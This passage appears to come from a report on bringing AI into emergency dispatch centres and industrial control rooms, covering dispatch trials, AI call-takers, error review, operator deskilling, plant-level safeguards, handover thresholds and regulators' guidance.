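A newer trial tested software on a narrower task, helping dispatchers choose which waiting patient should get the next ambulance. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied 1,245 situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting for the next free ambulance. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the software then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The researchers later checked whether the first ambulance had gone to the patient whose pulse, breathing and other vital signs turned out to be worst.

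Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the software's advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7% of cases, partly because ties counted as correct. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the software recommended in 80.9% of cases when they could see its advice and 54.0% when they couldn't.

This advice clearly influenced dispatchers more than the Danish alerts did. One likely reason is that the Swedish dispatchers had asked for it and had to choose somebody anyway, whereas Danish dispatchers who followed an alert had to send an extra doctor and ambulance that they might think unnecessary.

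Following the Swedish software every time would have raised the score to 72.2%, so dispatchers' overrides lowered it overall. A coloured marker showed the software's confidence level, but dispatchers followed its advice about as often when confidence was low (80.3%) as when it was high (81.7%). The advice was correct 67.4% of the time when confidence was low and 78.5% when it was high. The traffic light for physicians in Pakistan did seem to help, so a confidence marker needs testing with the people who will use it.

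The Swedish result is fragile. The researchers stopped the trial early so that it could go into a doctoral thesis, and they acknowledge that whether the main result is significant can depend on the random seed used to fill in missing data. Some dispatchers may also have pressed the button again when the software gave no advice. Lee and colleagues rate the risk of bias as high. The trial did not establish whether more patients survived.

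Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in ambulance call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026, and only these two were randomised trials. Eleven others developed new models, but none tested its model on independent data from elsewhere.

### What American centres automate first

Many American centres have started by using AI on the ten-digit non-emergency lines that people call about noise complaints, parking or police reports. The same staff often answer these lines and 911, so a caller with a routine question may wait a long time and still take up a call-taker's attention.

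Police1 reports that the San Diego County Sheriff's Office spent six months preparing an AI call-taker called Hyper. Staff supplied tens of thousands of recorded calls, tried to confuse the system, and sent its mistakes to the vendor. Hyper then answered real calls while staff watched and could step in, first for five minutes at a time, then ten, then a few hours. The office left it on around the clock only after it had performed well during the 12 busiest hours of the day. This sequence is sensible, but the published account doesn't give an error rate that Hyper had to meet before each step.

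Other centres have introduced AI at different speeds. In Sparks, Nevada, dispatchers helped write the rules for transferring calls, and the department tested them for four months, according to Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls*. Anoka County, Minnesota, planned about two weeks of trial runs, according to FOX 9's *Anoka County AI*. Westcomm, a regional centre in Massachusetts, chose a phased rollout with support for several languages, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).

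The table lists the main claims about workload. The figures for Jeffcom 911, which serves Jefferson County, Colorado, and for Monterey County come from NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency that visited centres and interviewed their leaders. Norfolk's figure comes from WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*, and Craighead County's comes from Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*.

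| Centre | Claimed effect on non-emergency calls |
|---|---|
| San Diego County, California | AI answers up to 20% |
| Sparks, Nevada | AI answered 25% in the first two weeks |
| Monterey County, California | 36% fewer for staff on average |
| Jeffcom 911, Colorado | Up to 40% fewer for staff |
| Norfolk, Virginia | AI handles over 40% |
| Craighead County, Arkansas | 56% less work for dispatchers in 30 days |

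These appear to be the centres' own figures, and they don't all count the same thing. A call might even count as handled by the AI if the caller gave up. The figures also don't show that emergencies get a faster response. San Diego's commander reports shorter answer times on 911, but the office had also been adding staff. Norfolk's manager expects faster responses but gave WTKR no data to show this.

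Some adoption figures come only from vendors. Aurelian, which makes an AI call-taker called Ava, says about 40% of departments in Washington state use it, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. Intrado (2026), which sells 911 technology, says nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI.

That is hard to reconcile with the December 2026 survey reported by Carey, in which 42% of centres were using, piloting or only evaluating AI. The two surveys may have counted different things, since one person can use a chatbot without the centre adopting anything. The 42% is a rough figure because several respondents may work at the same centre, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. It is hard to establish who sponsored the December survey or how respondents were chosen.

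On emergency lines, AI mostly transcribes calls and takes notes. Snohomish County, Washington, put Aurelian's Ava on its non-emergency line in 2024 and is now piloting the company's Cora on live 911 calls. Cora notes down details such as the address and shows the call-taker guidance for that type of emergency. Centres don't all follow this order. Norfolk already had live transcription of 911 calls when it launched its AI call-taker, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026).

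Transcripts of emergency calls need checking because speech software gets many words wrong, besides inventing text. In a set of simulated French emergency calls described by Lee and colleagues, Whisper's word error rate was 35.8%. A model tuned on such calls still had an error rate of 16.1%, or about one word in six.

### When an emergency sounds routine

When an AI call-taker answers a non-emergency line, it asks why the person is calling and may ask follow-up questions. In San Diego, the AI call-taker Hyper transfers the call to the 911 queue if it detects an emergency, if it cannot determine how to help, or if the caller asks for an operator. In Craighead County, words such as "breathing" and "fire" trigger an immediate transfer. Otherwise the AI answers the question, sends a link or passes the caller to another office.

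A needless transfer takes up a minute or two of a call-taker's time. The dangerous error is for the AI to treat an emergency as routine, because then no call-taker hears about it. Trigger words can't prevent this entirely, because a caller who says her husband has collapsed and won't wake up has used none of the words in the example above.

Craighead County has had errors of this kind. KASU's *Jonesboro Police Introduce AI Call Taker For Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported the launch of its system, Lezle, in September. Early on, Lezle told some people reporting car crashes to file a report online, although dispatchers would have sent an officer. A dispatcher described the error to K8 News, a local station, and said staff report such problems to administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmers. Taylor mentions no injuries from the error.

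Intrado says that no AI system has the authority to dispatch help or make any real-world decision without explicit human authorisation. But telling a crash caller to fill in an online form is, in effect, a decision not to send anyone. So an AI call-taker on a non-emergency line has more independence than a transcription tool on 911, where a person hears every word. When the AI finishes a call alone, it is no longer assisting an operator. Starting with routine calls limits the harm from most errors, but it also removes the person who would have noticed when a call wasn't routine.

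Someone therefore has to check the calls that the AI finished. If San Diego gets 1,500 non-emergency calls a day and Hyper handles 20% of them, that is 300 calls. If one in 1,000 of those were a misread emergency, Hyper would misread about two emergencies a week. To rule out that rate by the rule of three, staff would have to check 3,000 finished calls and find no misread emergencies. In Sparks, the AI's calls lasted about two minutes on average, so listening to 3,000 would take about 100 hours. Reading transcripts is quicker, but a transcript may repeat the mishearing that caused the error.

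In Lake County, Indiana, a staff member still reviews Ava's work, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*, and dispatchers in Anoka County check the AI's transcripts. It is hard to establish how many misread emergencies these reviews have found, though that figure would be more useful to other centres than the number of calls handled. Centres could also publish how long real emergency callers spend with the AI before it transfers them.

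### Standards

Two professional bodies, NENA and APCO International, issue much of the guidance for American 911 centres. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* announces a 2026 partnership to build APCO's call-handling protocols into CommsCoach ASSIST, a product sold by GovWorx. The partnership could help call-takers follow the protocols, but it also gives APCO an interest in the product's success. It is hard to find a limit from either body on how often an AI call-taker may misread an emergency.

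CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated Into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025) describes AI as a decision-support tool and says that centres need to evaluate its effects on operations, security and resilience, but this information sheet is not binding. In Europe, the AI Act's coming duties for emergency call triage may cover more systems than centres expect, arguably including those that decide which callers on a routine line reach an emergency operator.

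### Training call-takers who have little time

Centres are adding these tools while they are short of people to train. The U.S. Fire Administration's *New Survey of Emergency Communications Center Personnel Offers Insight* (2023) describes a survey of 841 staff in which 82% of centres were understaffed. In the 2025 edition, 74% of 1,379 respondents reported open positions, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. NENA ran both surveys with Carbyne, which sells emergency call technology and so benefits if centres see a need for it.

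San Diego's experience suggests that agencies can neglect their staff even in a careful launch. The commander told Police1 that his office should have explained Hyper better to its people, because some dispatchers worried they needed the AI's permission to send a deputy. A short briefing could have prevented that worry. Cottrell and Hsiung, in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave*, also warn that an undertrained call-taker may enter bad data into systems the whole agency relies on, much as happened in London.

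Simulated callers could give trainees more practice without taking up experienced staff's time. EMS1 reports that simulation and virtual reality are expected to replace long blocks of classroom teaching for new staff. However, the evidence is limited, and trials that follow call-takers from simulated calls to real ones are hard to find. Lee and colleagues describe a system that uses language models to simulate conversations between callers and dispatchers. Physicians judged its advice appropriate in 91% of simulated cases, but that doesn't show whether trainees learn from it. More encouragingly, AI feedback improved people's empathic communication in a trial by Kumar and colleagues, though the participants weren't answering emergency calls.

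### Do new staff lose practice?

Anoka County gets about 1,100 calls a day, two-thirds of them non-emergency, according to CBS News' *Anoka County to start using AI dispatcher for non-emergency calls*. If an AI call-taker finished 40% of the non-emergency calls, staff would handle about 807 calls a day, and emergencies would rise from 33% to 45% of their calls. New call-takers would have fewer easy calls to help them learn to type while listening, get an exact address and calm an angry caller.

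How much this matters depends on which calls no longer reach call-takers. Many of Lezle's calls were about records or warrants, and San Diego's system redirects people who need a different agency. A trainee probably learns little from the hundredth call of that kind. Noise complaints and minor crashes are better practice because some turn out to be serious. If the AI sorts the calls first, call-takers get less practice at noticing that a complaint about shouting next door is really about an assault, and they need that skill to review the AI's work. This could lead to never-skilling, but studies that measure it in call centres are hard to find.

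A centre can protect this practice with less risk than a hospital can, because a caller with a noise complaint may wait a few minutes longer if a trainee answers instead of the AI, while a patient may go home with an undetected growth if a doctor switches off a polyp detector. A centre could therefore send new staff a share of the non-emergency calls during their first months, and test them on recorded calls that begin as routine and turn into emergencies. This would also better prepare them for an outage, when they would suddenly have to take every call that the AI had been answering.

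## How should industrial sites bring AI into control rooms and maintenance?

If an AI call-taker fails, calls can wait in a queue until a person answers, but a chemical process keeps running if the AI tool adjusting it fails, so somebody has to take control straight away. A plant therefore has to establish which systems a tool can access, which depends on the tool's place in the operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical processes.

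Engineers usually describe operational technology in layers, using the Purdue Model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), published with agencies from Australia and five other countries, gives typical uses of AI for each layer.

| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplies the data that models learn from |
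| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control-room screens and supervisory systems | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including stored readings | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for planning and analysis |

For example, a cooling-water pump may have a sensor that measures vibration on its bearing and a local controller that adjusts its speed to keep the flow steady. Operators watch the flow on a screen and can change the target. A site-wide database stores years of readings, which a maintenance tool can analyse. Someone on the business network orders a replacement bearing.

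The tool needs readings from the lower levels, but it doesn't need to send anything back. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend pushing data out of the control network instead of giving an AI tool a standing connection into it. If the tool only receives data, it can't change the pump's speed even when it is wrong about the bearing.

### Advising on a repair, changing a setting

If an AI tool makes a wrong prediction about a pump bearing, the engineer who reads it, the planner who schedules the work and the technician who opens the pump can each question it before any repair. But a tool that moves a valve affects the process at once, and the agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They suggest putting maintenance advice through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If AI updates the control logic, they want safety thresholds or other sensors to prompt a person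 to intervene.

Some tools recommend a setting and leave the operator to enter it. If the process needs a new setting every two minutes, the operator has little time to check each one, so the plant should treat such a tool more like a controller than an adviser.

Even AI that only advises on maintenance can affect safety. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States, describes a hypothetical tool that looks for turbine maintenance a nuclear plant could cut. With less maintenance, the turbine might shut down unexpectedly more often, and each time the reactor would shut down too, putting extra demands on its safety systems. An engineer who approved each cut separately could easily miss the combined effect.

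The regulators classify AI uses by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the tool works. A tool that helps maintain safety systems could do serious harm, but people have time to verify its output, so the regulators call for a robust way to verify it. If nobody can verify the output in time, the plant has to rely either on the tool working properly or on another, more robust system to limit the damage.

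### Tests before the tool reaches the process

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise sites to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. Sites that still want AI should start by testing it on separate equipment, using simple simulations that allow many quick trials. They should then test it on more realistic systems with hardware in the loop, such as a real controller connected to a simulated process. The tool should go into the working plant only after these stages, and it should be tested further there.

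The simulated stages matter most for tools that control a process, because engineers learn less from running them in silent mode. A maintenance tool can run silently for six months while engineers compare its predictions with the pumps that fail. Engineers can also compare a silent control tool's choices with the operators' choices, but the process responds only to the operators' settings, so nobody learns what the tool's settings would have done.

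Once the tool is in use, the agencies recommend limiting its active control unless a person is in the loop, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems. Each plant has to choose its own thresholds and leave enough time for a handover. Suppose a distillation column must stay below 110°C, its temperature can rise by 0.5°C a minute, and an operator needs ten minutes to understand the situation and steady the column. The tool then has to hand over by 105°C (110 − 0.5 × 10), since a handover at 109°C would leave the operator only two minutes.

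Conventional equipment can also limit the settings the tool can request. The nuclear regulators point out that if every setting within the limits is safe, the plant depends less on the AI being right. The limits also have to account for combinations of settings, since two valve positions that are each safe alone may be dangerous together.

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false answers. Using a model to find a procedure for an operator to read seems compatible with this advice. Using one to summarise 40 alarms and name a likely cause is a harder case, because the operator still makes the decision but may base it entirely on the summary. Models have improved a lot since December 2025, but an operator with alarms sounding still has little time to check a fluent explanation.

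All of this guidance is voluntary, and it cites little evidence on training. Its three references are a blog post on network access, a slide presentation on functional safety and a web page about language-model settings. Its advice on operators is sensible but rests on expert judgement.

### When the tool and the instruments disagree

The agencies give that advice because they worry that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may misread its output. They recommend teaching staff to check the output against other sensors or their own senses, and writing procedures for what to do if it is invalid.

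The guidance includes a fictional example in which a site wants AI to detect generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25%. The example lists only one risk, that the site might replace equipment too early. It doesn't cover missed failures or what staff should do when their own checks contradict the tool.

Suppose the tool predicts that a generator's bearing will fail within 30 days. The operator checks the vibration and temperature, and both are normal.

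Normal readings are weaker evidence against the prediction than they seem, because such tools are meant to detect faults before readings reach the usual alarm limits. An engineer from Curtiss-Wright, which makes such software, explained this at a meeting summarised in NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026). He also said most of the software's alarms come from bad or unreliable instruments. The operator may therefore be looking at an early generator fault, a faulty sensor or a false alarm.

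An invented example illustrates how much a check that finds nothing wrong should reassure the operator. A site has 20 generators, and two fail in a typical year. The tool assesses each generator monthly, or 240 assessments a year in total. Two of those assessments fall in the month before a failure. If the tool catches 80% of coming failures and gives a false warning in 5% of the other cases, it will produce about 1.6 correct warnings and 11.9 false ones a year, so a warning has about a 12% chance of being right.

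Suppose a careful check by hand finds something wrong with 70% of failing generators and 10% of sound ones. After a normal check, the chance that the warning is right falls to about 4%:

(1.6 × 0.3) / (1.6 × 0.3 + 11.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.04

After an abnormal check, the chance of failure rises to about 48%. A 4% chance of failure would rarely justify shutting the generator down, but it is still about five times the risk for an average generator in an average month. The calculation assumes that the check and the tool make independent errors. If both depend on the same vibration sensor, the check adds much less, so the operator should use a handheld instrument for the check if possible.

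A written procedure could look like this:

| What the operator finds | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| The handheld reading differs from the screen | Reports the sensor as suspect, and tells the security team if nobody can explain the difference |
| Readings are normal and have been steady for months | Keeps the generator running, tells the maintenance engineer and repeats the check every week for 30 days |
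| Readings are normal but rising | Asks the engineer for an early inspection and makes sure that a standby generator is available |
| A reading is above its alarm limit | Follows the alarm procedure, including shutdown if required, whatever the tool predicts |

The main advantage of a 30-day warning is that a real fault has time to become visible, and the weekly checks make use of that time. The operator should leave the warning open until the engineer closes it, and the engineer should record the results of any inspection so that the site can learn how often the tool is right.

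The last row also applies when the tool has predicted no failure. Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues (2025) at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) showed why in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*. They used a reactor simulator to train two models, one to detect faults in the pumps that circulate water through the reactor and the other to identify the type of fault. In 27 test runs with known types of fault, the models detected and correctly identified every fault, within 7.4 seconds on average.

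The researchers then simulated a leaking heat exchanger tube, a fault the models had not been trained on. The detector could not tell it from normal running, apparently because none of the seven readings it monitored captured the leak, so an operator would have seen no alarm. The perfect score on known faults, 27 out of 27, is also compatible with an error rate of about 10% on similar faults. The researchers had introduced each fault instantly, whereas a bearing usually wears out gradually, so the test provides little evidence about predictions 30 days ahead.

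Someone has to be near a machine to check it with their own senses. At the NRC meeting, an engineer from TerraPower, whose first reactor is due to start in 2030, said the company hopes eventually to monitor nine units from one central location. Staff there could compare sensor readings but could not hear or touch a pump. A site that moves monitoring elsewhere should keep someone at the plant who can check the machines in person and knows how they normally sound.

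### Documents at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear power plant, first used AI for paperwork. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) describes Neutron Enterprise, a tool that helps staff search technical documents. A vice president at PG&E, which runs the plant, called it a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". She estimated that before the tool, staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, roughly the work of seven or eight full-time employees. Measurements of the time the tool has saved are hard to find.

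PG&E planned the introduction in stages. The first users could search only public regulatory documents. For the third quarter of 2025, PG&E planned to give more staff access and add the plant's own instructions and reports, with AI summaries. This order is sensible because a wrong summary of a plant instruction is more likely to lead to a mistake on the equipment. It is unclear whether PG&E kept to the schedule.

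The head of Atomic Canyon, the startup that makes the tool, argues that it carries little risk because staff can search the old way if it doesn't find what they need. But they will only do that if they realise something is missing, and if the tool finds four of five relevant documents, the search looks complete. Atomic Canyon says its models are 40% more accurate than existing products, according to Utility Dive, but it would be more useful for the plant to know how many relevant documents they miss. Staff could measure this by repeating a sample of searches by hand, which would also keep them in practice.

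A state-appointed safety committee learned about the project from the news. After two fact-finding visits, it had no safety concerns. The visits ended in January 2025, before the project's planned expansion to internal documents, so they do not replace a new review at that stage.

### Two valves in a chemical plant

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company, lets AI control part of a distillation column, which separates chemicals by their boiling points. The column produces butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Changes in heat or in the incoming mixture can affect both quality and energy use, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the AI's maker, Yokogawa. Staff had adjusted the valves by hand because existing automatic controllers could not handle the task, according to Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR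 use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*.

The AI uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. The companies first let it control the process for 35 days. It then ran the column for almost a year before they formally adopted it in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the AI operates two valves and remains in routine use.

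Jotup's *In a World First, Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*, a reprint of the companies' announcement, reports as its main result that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. All these figures come from the companies or from coverage close to them, and they concern one column. A year of operation is good evidence that the controller can handle ordinary process changes, but weaker evidence about rare emergencies, which may not have occurred in that year.

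This tool acts by itself, so it is not an AI assistant. The staff who used to work the valves are now in much the same position as the operators Bainbridge described. Measurements of how well ENEOS staff can still control the column by hand are hard to find.

A plant in this position could have operators run the column by hand one day a month, in calm conditions. If AI control uses 60 units of steam a day and manual control uses 100, a 30-day month would take 1,840 units instead of 1,800, or about 2% more. The extra steam would be worth it if the practice works, but nobody has shown that one day a month is enough, and several shifts would have to share that day.

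### Grid control rooms

Grid operators have to balance electricity supply and demand continuously, so they pay power producers to be ready to adjust output at short notice. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, has an AI tool that decides how much of this reserve power to use, picks the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. The control-room staff keep an overview.

Other grid tools have less independence. VDE (2026) describes GridCompanion, an assistant from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST that helps control-room staff analyse problems but doesn't intervene in the grid. It runs on the grid operator's own computers, so no data has to leave the site. California ISO, the state's grid operator, has been piloting a language model that helps process requests to take equipment out of service for planned maintenance, according to its *Exploring AI to support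 smarter grid management*. The work is slow enough for people to check, but a mistake could still lead them to approve two outages that the grid can't handle together.

Published error rates for these grid tools are hard to find, as are figures on how often staff override them. The examples show what grid operators are willing to try, but they give other control rooms little basis for estimating the benefits or risks.

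### What the US nuclear regulator says

The NRC describes its existing framework as generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that may need clarification. Between June 2023 and October 2024, it had its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides reviewed for how well they would work with AI. The Markup reports that a commission-sponsored study published that October found fewer than 100 gaps, but it found no practical AI standards from elsewhere that could help fill them. Nuclear Engineering International includes periodic testing and monitoring among the gaps.

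The NRC is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because of a September 2026 executive order, according to its *Super Intelligence* (2026). Both terms refer to the same technologies, so readers can find the agency's current position by searching for "super intelligence".

The NRC is exploring a system in which riskier tools for monitoring equipment get more scrutiny. Slides from NRC (2026) list four factors: how important the equipment is to safety; whether the tool describes, diagnoses or predicts; what happens if it fails; and how well proven the technology is. A familiar tool that describes the condition of an office heating pump would need little review, while a novel one that predicts when safety valves need maintenance would need much more.

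The joint paper by the three regulators is more cautious, pointing out that no method exists for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail. A plant therefore can't include an AI tool in its safety calculations as it would a pressure switch, and may have to rely on the surrounding systems to limit the harm if the tool fails.

The paper also describes how AI changes the operator's job. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits, and they have learned to trust their gauges because gauges are predictable and their faults are usually easy to spot. With AI, operators may trust the tool too little or stop checking it. The regulators suggest that training should cover how to recognise an AI failure, how to take control and when to give it back. They state that the paper is not a requirement or guidance.

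*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock review in which two national laboratories and the NRC prepared and examined an application for AI that monitors a sodium purification system. The reviewers asked how losing a faulty sensor would affect the tool, how staff would decide that it needed recalibration, and how it would fit into existing maintenance procedures. They also listed too much trust in AI as a possible cause of unsafe decisions. Sites outside the nuclear industry could ask the same questions before approving a tool for live use.

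### How little is known about the operators

Villarreal and colleagues tested models without operators, and neither the formaldehyde plant experiment nor the Berlin experiments measured how often trained plant operators accept wrong advice.

There is even less evidence on deskilling. Medicine has the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, but comparable measurements of plant operators are hard to find, so industrial sites have to extrapolate from doctors, airline pilots and accountants. CISA and ASD's ACSC list skill erosion as a risk but do not estimate how fast it happens. They also suggest that human oversight helps keep people trained, which may be true if operators regularly work out the answer themselves. Bainbridge's argument gives little reason to expect the same benefit from watching a screen.

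Plants with a training simulator could measure how an AI tool affects crews' skills better than most hospitals can, because a simulator can give every crew the same fault. A site could test its crews without the tool before introducing it, then test them every six months on new faults of similar difficulty. Crews at a unit that doesn't have the tool yet could take the same tests for comparison. The site should score whether crews find the right cause as well as how quickly they act, since accuracy tends to fade faster than speed. Some sessions can also serve as outage drills if the tool stops without warning partway through.
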